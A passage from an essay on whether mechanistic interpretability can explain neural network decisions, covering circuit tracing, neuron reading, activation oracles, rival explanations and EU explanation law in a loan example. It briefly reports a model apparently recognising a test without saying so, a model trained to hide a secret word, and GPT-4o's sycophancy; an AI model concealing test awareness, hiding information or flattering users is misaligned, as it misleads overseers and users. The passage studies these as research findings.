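Interventions on the original model are the main defence against premise 2. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on other features. The rankings of measured effects and of the influence predicted by the graphs had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and to the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers,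 which is a reason to trust short paths through a graph more than long ones.

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that when attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly certain to appear, because it follows from how they calculate the graph's arrows. Only the indirect effects test the graph. In their case studies, they also tended to change whole groups of features at once and to report the range of layers where the effect was greatest. They describe this degree of validation as very coarse.

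Interventions also tend to test the steps in the graph. In the toy network, changing the comparisons would immediately refute the transcoder's circuit, but a researcher working from the circuit would have no reason to try it.

A successful intervention can also be hard to interpret. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly Hewitt added it to the activations. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should give more of that concept. Two other directions each steered towards one task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, so ordinary features may not. But Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well beyond their usual values to change an output, and Hewitt's result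 suggests that the effects at such strengths may differ in kind from those at normal strengths.

Researchers can answer premise 1 by reporting the error. An error node shows where the imitation fails and how much of the output depends on that failure, which is much more informative than a single figure for how often LIME agrees with a model. The total size of the error is less informative, because a small part of the activations may determine the answer. Readable features also don't guarantee that the imitation is faithful. Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights concluded that the usual summary scores often cannot show whether an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

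### Reading the neurons instead

If the replacement model causes the problem, researchers could try to work without one. Cammarata recommends this and complains that people who train replacement models usually end up ignoring the original. They had a reason to, because the original's neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now thinks that most of a neuron's apparently unrelated meanings developed from a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

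Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the approach on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off.

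Circuit tracing does not need a transcoder either. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse an account of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do, and built a version of circuit tracing that works on neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap removed another obstacle when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, so making a model get one wrong usually requires changing a lot of them, but these neurons generally represent related concepts.

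Ameisen and colleagues, however, compared neurons with transcoders in 2025 and found the transcoders substantially better on every measure, including readability. The model that Tigges and colleagues chose also seems favourable. For the same 2.9% rise in loss, inneratom-ai had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of the neurons in Gemma 3 models, compared with 7.8% in theirs. Tigges and colleagues also left one part of their model untouched. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of the work but notes that researchers wanted interpretability largely for problems that nobody anticipated. Good descriptions of how neurons behave on ordinary text may not be enough for that.

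Reading neurons would answer premise 1 better than any improvement to transcoders, because there would be no second network whose behavior could differ from the model's. Some approximation would remain, since removing a network's weak activations changes it slightly, and a description that repairs 73% of the damage is incomplete. If Linsefors is right about superposition in the residual stream, researchers may also still need some kind of translation there. But these simplifications would start from the model's own parts, so a researcher could check each one without first asking whether the part exists.

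### Language models that describe activations

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed circuit tracing, has moved away from trying to decompose networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety soon, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. For that purpose, researchers may only need to know what a model is representing at a given moment, not all the steps that led there.

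One way to find out is to use a second language model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model, the oracle, that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers run the other model on some text, record its activations, and insert them into the oracle's prompt in place of dummy tokens, followed by a question in plain English. They train the oracle on questions whose answers they know, such as which words came before or after the ones whose activations they recorded. Then they test it on unfamiliar problems, such as recovering a secret word that a model has been trained not to reveal.

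This explains one black box with another, which is close to what Rudin warned against. It also makes errors harder to measure, because researchers can compare a sparse autoencoder's numerical output with the real activations, but they can't compare an English sentence with them in the same way.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for describing a model's activations in words. The method trains two language models together. The first describes an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped to reveal cases in which the model appeared to recognise a test without mentioning it.

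However, the training rewards a description for helping the second model rebuild the activation accurately, not for being true. A description could include a false detail that the second model ignores, or an odd phrase that the two models use as a code, and the rebuilt activation would be just as accurate. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their cases with independent methods, such as varying the prompt.

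Other work confirms that such checks are necessary. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* that existing describers can omit or invent information. The researchers propose first reconstructing the text behind an activation, then having a separate model answer questions about that text, so that people can at least see what an answer is based on. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) suggests that a describer may have to learn from the same kind of data as the model it inspects, which would be a problem for anyone inspecting a model whose training data is secret.

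An oracle's failure to mention a concept is not good evidence that the concept is absent either, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned oracle can omit a concept that is present in the activations. Users also can't rely on an oracle's written confidence, because *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that for some oracles it barely predicts whether they are right.

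*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) offers a more direct check. Feng's model writes example texts that should strongly activate a direction, rather than a description of the direction. Anyone with the original model can run it on these texts to see whether they activate the direction. The texts activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features held out of training. A person still has to work out what the examples have in common, and the check covers only what activates a direction, not what the original model then does with it.

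## Whether a network has only one correct explanation

Two different explanations may both pass every check against the original network. This matters when somebody has to choose which one to give as the reason for a decision. Suppose a bank's lending network refused an applicant because of her debts according to one explanation, and because of her address according to the other. She might have grounds to challenge the second, so the bank has a motive to give her the first. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that post-hoc explanations in general leave so much room for choice that a company can find one nobody can contest, even without trying to fool a particular explanation method.

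This is a harder version of premise 2. The Clock and the Pizza were algorithms in different networks, and researchers could tell them apart by looking inside. Here, people who can see all of a single network still disagree about what steps it carries out.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's standards single out one explanation. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value uniquely. By analogy, they call explanations identifiable if only one meets a fixed standard of validity. They count two explanations as incompatible if both explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

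### Two ways to compute XOR

Their main example is XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute it:

| A | B | A or B | Not both | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One circuit could compute "A or B" and "not both A and B", and output 1 when both results are true. Another could compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", and output 1 when either result is true. The two circuits give the same output for every input, so we couldn't tell them apart by their outputs, but we might expect to do so by examining their intermediate steps.

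Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. These networks are small enough for a computer to search through every possible explanation. The researchers tried two strategies, which together cover most work in the field.

Researchers using the first strategy, "where-then-what", start by looking for a circuit, which here means a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. They then look for a logic gate that each neuron in the circuit might compute. A gate is acceptable if some cut-off on the neuron's activation separates the cases where the gate gives 1 from those where it gives 0. One network contained 85 circuits, with an average of 536 acceptable interpretations each.

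A neuron from another of their networks shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. Its activation was lowest when both inputs were 1, higher when only one was, and highest when neither was. With a cut-off at −0.003 the neuron computes "not both", and with a cut-off at 0.321 it computes "neither". A second neuron had the same pattern. In half of the circuit's 24 interpretations, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other half they swap roles.

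The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts from an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to test which neurons could correspond to its variables. In the network with 85 circuits, Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the neurons. In the other network, they tried 56 formulas for XOR. Four passed, with 12 ways of matching them to the neurons. The interventions excluded far more than the first strategy did, but more than one explanation still remained.

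The four formulas are more alike than they look. One is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Another, "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", is the same formula with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate steps, and it uses the same neurons. Merging such pairs leaves two formulas and six ways of matching them to the network. The longer formula only adds a redundant step to the shorter one. But even the shorter formula can be matched to the network in two ways, with "A or B" assigned to either of two neurons, and the interventions support both.

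The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second, excluding networks with no valid explanation. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

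These counts partly reflect how simple XOR is, since a circuit only has to get four combinations of inputs right. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in those models should show why.

### Rival circuits in language models

An audit is of little use if a second auditor with the same tool would report something incompatible. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether this happens, using GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Mahale ran the same circuit-finding software under thousands of combinations of settings, all from published implementations. A fixed procedure then turned each circuit into a statement for the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems.

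Two statements chosen at random differed 73% of the time. The most common one attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising because the settings include different measures of success, and the circuit that can do a task by itself need not be the one whose removal does the most damage. But with the measure held fixed, 59% of pairs still differed. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by the layers they pointed to, 27% of pairs differed. These results cover one small model and one task, but a company could have filed either of the two most common statements in good faith.

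Circuits can also look different without working differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections that appeared with only one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Mahale also checked whether the GPT-2 circuits worked differently, and found that their behaviour was almost uncorrelated, so their differences were not just superficial.

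Redundancy is another source of disagreement. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone often made a model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Two researchers who each found one of these subsets would both be right that it was enough to change the preference, but wrong if they called it the only cause.

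Sometimes there is only one candidate explanation. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined five models that shared the design of GPT-2 small and differed only in their random starting weights. In each model, exactly one of the possible pairs of its 144 attention heads carried the answer reliably enough to pass their threshold. With a stricter threshold, some of the models needed three heads.

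### Training the same autoencoder twice

Sparse autoencoders also start training from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If the features belong to the language model, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on identical activations with different seeds and paired their features across autoencoders to match as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the direction it reads from and the direction it writes to each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

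Only 42% of features were shared between training runs for Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a feature with a clear meaning may not appear in another run. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller proportion of their features, while those with an older design that uses ReLU shared a larger proportion. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a full list of what the model uses.

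Later work makes this look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. We can't compare this directly with the 30%, because the models and autoencoders were different. The features that nearly always reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token, while those that almost never did tended to respond to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words. Even these unstable features lay in much the same region of activation space from one run to the next, so different runs may simply divide that region into different features.

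More training data also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features strictly matched. With 50 million, 29% did. They also prove that the features will eventually agree under certain conditions, including that all the best solutions contain the same features. If several sets of features are equally good, more data will not determine which one an autoencoder learns.

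### One computation, many summaries

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single correct explanation, the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They call this its ur-explanation. To defend the idea, they extend their argument about miracles from researchers' accounts to the network itself. A network that predicts new cases very well would be miraculously lucky if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world, so they conclude that it must contain an explanation for researchers to find. A researcher's account that passes the tests should then be close to that explanation.

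This is a reasonable argument that a successful account is roughly true, but it doesn't show that the account is the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. The success of one is no evidence against the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument does answer the suspicion that there is nothing real to explain because people can find many explanations. The XOR networks are a weak counterexample to that argument, since a function with four possible inputs leaves almost nothing new to predict.

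In one sense, a network has only one correct explanation. A list of every calculation the network performs on an input is true and complete, but nobody would learn much from it. Competing explanations arise when people shorten the list, because they can do so in many ways.

Several short accounts can therefore be true at different levels of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". For the XOR neuron with three levels of activation, "not both" and "neither" are rough summaries of the more detailed fact that its activation falls as more inputs are 1. The two conflicted because Méloux and colleagues allowed each neuron only two values. The same reasoning applies when one autoencoder has a general feature and a larger one splits it into several specific features. It does not apply to Mahale's statements,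 because they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail, but one refers to early layers and the other to late layers.

### Tests that exclude rivals

Some rival explanations pass only because the tests are lenient. In a separate experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But giving the neurons their activations from *other* capital questions changed almost nothing, because those activations were nearly the same whatever the question. This is strong evidence that the neurons don't represent the particular city.

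Researchers can also make a test too easy by allowing complicated translations between activations and an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. Even networks with random weights scored over 80% on interchange interventions. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only linear translations, but then they have to assume that the network represents the variables linearly.

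The compact proofs of Wu and colleagues are stricter still. Two earlier accounts fell short of them, including the one in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), which had itself urged researchers to treat proposed mechanisms as theories until thoroughly tested. For larger networks, *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when researchers replace the examples used to find it with equivalent ones.

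Stricter tests can rule out false explanations, but they can't rule out a second explanation that is also true. If either of two groups of neurons is enough to change an answer, an explanation based on each will pass. The remedy is a more complete explanation, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should have to show that a part makes no difference before leaving it out. Someone who located "A or B" in one neuron of the XOR network would then have to consider the other neuron too, and might end up describing both.

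For many purposes, the surviving explanations only need to agree on the point at issue. A hospital that wants to know whether its X-ray network relies on the word "portable" does not need to know which neurons detect the word. The claims that He and colleagues tested leave such details open. One example is that *some* set of at most two heads carries an answer. The team certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. But their theory also shows that no number of experiments can exclude a rival explanation that predicts the same result for every experiment researchers are able to run.

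### Many models or many explanations

Interpretable models aren't unique either, because many different models may fit the same data about equally well (the Rashomon set). A defendant might learn that another, equally accurate rule list would have led to her release. She could reasonably object to the court's choice of model, but the explanation wouldn't be in doubt, because the court used one list and everybody can see which rule applied. If the court used a neural network instead, there could be several explanations of how that one network produced its output.

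Even decision trees partly share this second problem. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), which Rudin co-wrote, describes two trees that both answer yes only if two conditions hold, but check those conditions in opposite orders. The trees always agree on complete data, but a common measure of importance ranks the conditions differently in each. If the first condition is unknown and the second is false, the tree that checks the first condition first cannot answer, although the answer must be no.

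Different decision trees often make identical predictions. On the COMPAS data, McTavish and colleagues found an average of 12,785 near-optimal trees but only 2,135 that differed in their predictions. They rewrite each tree as a minimal list of conditions that are enough for a yes or a no, and equivalent trees all produce the same list. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast way to check whether two trees are equivalent, which no one can do for two explanations of a large network.

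Even then, more than one explanation can be correct. An applicant may meet two of the conditions on Rudin's list for refusing a loan, and the bank could truthfully cite either. But if the bank publishes the list, she can find the other condition herself.

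## Whether a judge, doctor or applicant can use a mechanistic account

Even if researchers settled these disputes and a bank had one true account of how its neural network came to refuse a loan, the applicant would still have to be able to use it. Premises 3 and 4 can both hold even when an explanation is true, because it may leave out too much, and people may still struggle to catch mistakes or to combine the model's output with what they know.

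Suppose the network scores each applicant from 40 entries, and the bank lends to people who score 600 or more. One applicant scores 588, and the bank sends her the circuit behind her score. The circuit has 300 features, all correctly labelled in plain words, such as "rent takes over a third of income", and each feeds about ten others. Reading the roughly 3,000 connections at ten seconds each would take her more than eight hours. The circuit leaves out nothing that matters, so premise 3 as Rudin put it does not apply, but few applicants would finish reading it. If someone shortens it for her, premise 3 applies again, because the short version may omit the step that decided her case.

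### What she and the loan officer could do with it

Her first concern might be a mistake in her data, such as a card payment that the bank recorded as missed although she had made it. She can find this by reading the 40 entries, without any explanation of the network. To show that the mistake mattered, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with his COMPAS form, she needs the bank to correct the entry and run the network again. This requires access to the network but no understanding of how it works. If the score rises to 603, the mistake had lowered it.

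The circuit is more useful for mistakes that are not in the entries. Say she is a nurse whose pay varies because she works extra shifts, and the irregular deposits have activated a feature labelled "self-employed". Every entry is correct, but she is not self-employed. She could spot this by reading only the labels, which would take about 25 minutes at five seconds each. An analyst could then switch the feature off and see how far the score moved. SHAP might have shown that her deposits lowered the score, but not that the network had represented her as self-employed.

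This use depends heavily on accurate labels. If the feature only tracks irregular deposits, and "self-employed" was an analyst's guess at what they mean, the applicant would be contesting a mistake the network didn't make.

The loan officer has a different problem when he learns that the applicant really did miss two other payments, but only because she was in hospital, and that she has since recovered. The network has no entry for illness. On a simple scorecard, he could see how many points the missed payments took off and decide how many to restore. In the network, that number depends on her other entries, but he can still measure it by marking the payments as made and running the network again. If her score rises to 611, the missed payments had lowered it by 23 points, and she qualifies if he restores a little over half of them.

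The officer can't learn from the rerun whether the network has already reduced the penalty. It might contain a feature for a brief lapse followed by full repayment, which lowers the penalty from 40 points to 23. An officer who knew this might excuse less. Rudin complained that people cannot tell whether a black box already reflects what they know. Here the officer could tell from a circuit, if someone found the relevant feature for him.

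A mechanistic account may leave the bank with two things to troubleshoot, the network and the account itself. A true account has no errors to mislead anybody, but the bank only knows it is true if somebody has checked it, and a scorecard needs no such check. A circuit for one applicant may not describe how the network handles the next, and retraining the network could make all the old circuits obsolete. If the circuit came from a transcoder rather than the original neurons, the bank also has a second network to maintain.

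### Whether a short account exists

The applicant would presumably ask for a shorter version. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that an accurate short version may not exist for large models. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of more than a billion. They suggest that if such compression were possible, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

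Hendrycks and Hiscott expect compression to lose the edge cases, the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who remarked that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. They also compare models with people. A driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over another, because many small factors contributed and none stood out.

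Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence includes a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to starting from the smallest parts, not to looking inside models. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules, and Hendrycks helped to develop this approach.

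Size matters less in the loan case, since a network that reads 40 entries can be much smaller than a terabyte. For a large language model, the objection seems largely right about explanations of the *whole* model. It has the same form as Rudin's dilemma about completely faithful explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more hopeful view, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, and the weak version is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. They worry that a network may rely on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. If these are common and important, mechanistic interpretability can't succeed, so it can succeed only if at least the weak version is true.

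They present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing for it, and don't define the class of complexity. In computer science, any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and they hope to find a similar result for understanding. But such a simulation can be extremely slow. Their optimism likewise assumes enough time, good explanations and aids to memory, which a research team may have but a loan applicant does not. The principle also concerns whether people can grasp a network's concepts, not how many there are. The applicant understands the concepts in her circuit, such as rent and overdrafts, but struggles because there are 300 features.

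In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. Potts accepts that current methods may not be good enough and treats this as a reason to look for better ones. That is a fair reason to continue the research, but biologists have made enormous progress without being able to give a short account of a whole organism, so the comparison offers little hope of a short account of a whole network.

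Potts also acknowledged that when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and that as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped to find the cause or fix it. If his own livelihood depended on a model's safety, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the longer term, and a bank might reasonably do the same.

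### One question about one decision

But the applicant doesn't need to understand the whole network. A true answer about one decision can be far shorter than the model, as with Rudin's list of conditions for refusing a loan. "Would I have got the loan if I had earned €200 a month more?" has a one-word answer, so the argument from compression doesn't apply.

"Why did you refuse me?" is harder to answer, because there may be no main reason. Suppose that her score is the sum of many small effects, and that no feature lowers it by more than half a point. She is 12 points short, so at least 24 features make up the shortfall. A letter giving three main reasons would be misleading even if all three were real. A true circuit would reveal this parking-space problem but not solve it. There may still be a short answer to what would have changed the result, since another €200 a month might have brought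 her score to 600.

An explanation of the network's decision about one applicant may not hold for the next, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's concern about edge cases applies here too. A regulator who wants to know that the network *never* penalises people for a hospital stay needs a claim about all applicants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants a guarantee needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to make a rough adjustment. They add that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has.

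An answer can also be short and true but irrelevant. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. The radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map doesn't show risk factors or what to do next. It might help her more to know whether a high score came from the lesion or from tissue elsewhere in the breast, because she would then know where to look again. A circuit might show this, but only if someone has first picked out the few features relevant to her question.

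### What European law asks for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still make such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. It must then at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Whether the loan officer can weigh a hospital stay therefore depends partly on the law.

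Article 22 does not mention explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union derived a right to an explanation from Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information it sent her even indicated that her credit was very good.

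An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and a year's worth of other scores for comparison. The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

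By this standard, the bank could not meet its duty by sending the applicant the 300-feature circuit, because that describes every step in detail. A simple but false explanation would also fail, because it would not describe what the bank actually applied. Telling her that she would have qualified with €200 more a month might well be enough, and the bank can work that out by running the network a few times. The judgment also places the right to check one's data for mistakes in a different part of Article 15 from the right to an explanation, and checking the missed card payment likewise did not require the circuit.

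A court might be better able to use the circuit. When a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. An expert advising the judge can spend days on a circuit and could check whether the bank's short explanation matches what the network did, which the applicant cannot do. The expert could also look for things the bank would not volunteer. Article 22 generally forbids automated decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin. If the network had inferred the applicant's ethnicity from her address and lowered her score because of it, the bank could still send her a true letter about her income that never mentioned this.

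The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under Article 86 (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*), people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that someone bases on a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

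The date from which Article 86 applies is unclear. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment published in July 2026 postponed the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems, and for credit scoring they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which is not among the exceptions listed in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. On a literal reading, it has therefore applied since August 2026, but to a category of systems whose defining rules do not yet apply. An applicant who relied on it before December 2027 could expect the lender to dispute whether it applied.

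Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions, according to a manual for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025). It requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements", and a circuit supplies neither. The system's role depends on how the bank uses it, such as whether officers ever overrule the score, and no one could read that from the weights. To give the main elements, somebody has to choose among the 300 features, and that choice could be fairly arbitrary when a decision is made up of many small effects.

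Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the opacity of models is "literally a legal blocker" for some uses, and gave the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions. He did not name a particular law, and some countries may well be stricter than the EU. But if a European court accepts a statement of what would have changed the result, a bank can explain an opaque model's decision without examining its internals. Amodei argued more persuasively that companies avoid such models in high-stakes finance because they can't fully set limits on the models' behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. Running the network again for one applicant doesn't solve that problem. Amodei also said Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that particularly need to explain decisions, so the company has a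 commercial interest here.

### What people who use explanations report

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Fifteen of them (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. About three quarters still said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, though eight of the 34 had not checked whether their explanations were correct.

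Only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability, while 24 had used methods like LIME and SHAP, so the figures mainly describe the older methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues also heard from nine people who used only interpretable models. Three of the nine had trouble explaining results to end users, and three did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Nine people are too few to support a comparison, but an interpretable model evidently doesn't guarantee that its users can explain it to others.

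Their second survey covered 617 papers on explaining models from three large machine-learning conferences. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and its answers agreed with the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25. It classed 19% of the papers as mainly about mechanistic interpretability. Of all 617 papers, 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful, but only 11% reported a study with human users. The survey doesn't show how many mechanistic papers included a user study, but even if all the user studies had been in mechanistic papers, about two in five of those papers would have had none. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

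Moshkovitz and colleagues want such studies to measure whether people do a task better with an explanation, not whether they find it convincing. In the loan case, researchers could give loan officers a set of refusals with planted mistakes, some in the entries and some in the network's inferences from them. One group would get the circuit, another would get only its labels, and a third would get no explanation but could change entries and rerun the network. The third group would probably do well at finding the wrong entries, so the circuit would be useful only if it helped officers find the false inferences in the time they have.

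## Whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists

The loan officers would not need a circuit if the bank could replace its network with a scorecard that predicts defaults equally well. According to premise 5, it usually can. The evidence for this is good when the data are tables with meaningful columns, such as age, income and prior offences. It is mixed for images, and there is hardly any for language.

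### Rule lists and other models for tables

CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, looks for the rule list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the data and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.01, and that a list of three rules is wrong about 35% of people while a list of 20 rules is wrong about 30%. The short list scores 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38 and the long one 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so CORELS prefers the short one.

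Older methods, such as the CART algorithm of 1984, build a decision tree one question at a time and then prune it. Rudin writes that these methods may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS guarantees that no other rule list has a lower total penalty for errors and length. Trying every list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out huge numbers of lists at once. It took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

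The guarantee matters because when a CART tree predicts badly, nobody can tell whether all small trees are inaccurate or CART missed the good ones. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, thinks Breiman, a statistician who helped invent CART, confused the two. In 2001 he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, and concluded that accuracy generally requires complexity. Computers can now find the best small trees in seconds or minutes, and Rudin argues that these predict much better than the trees Breiman graded.

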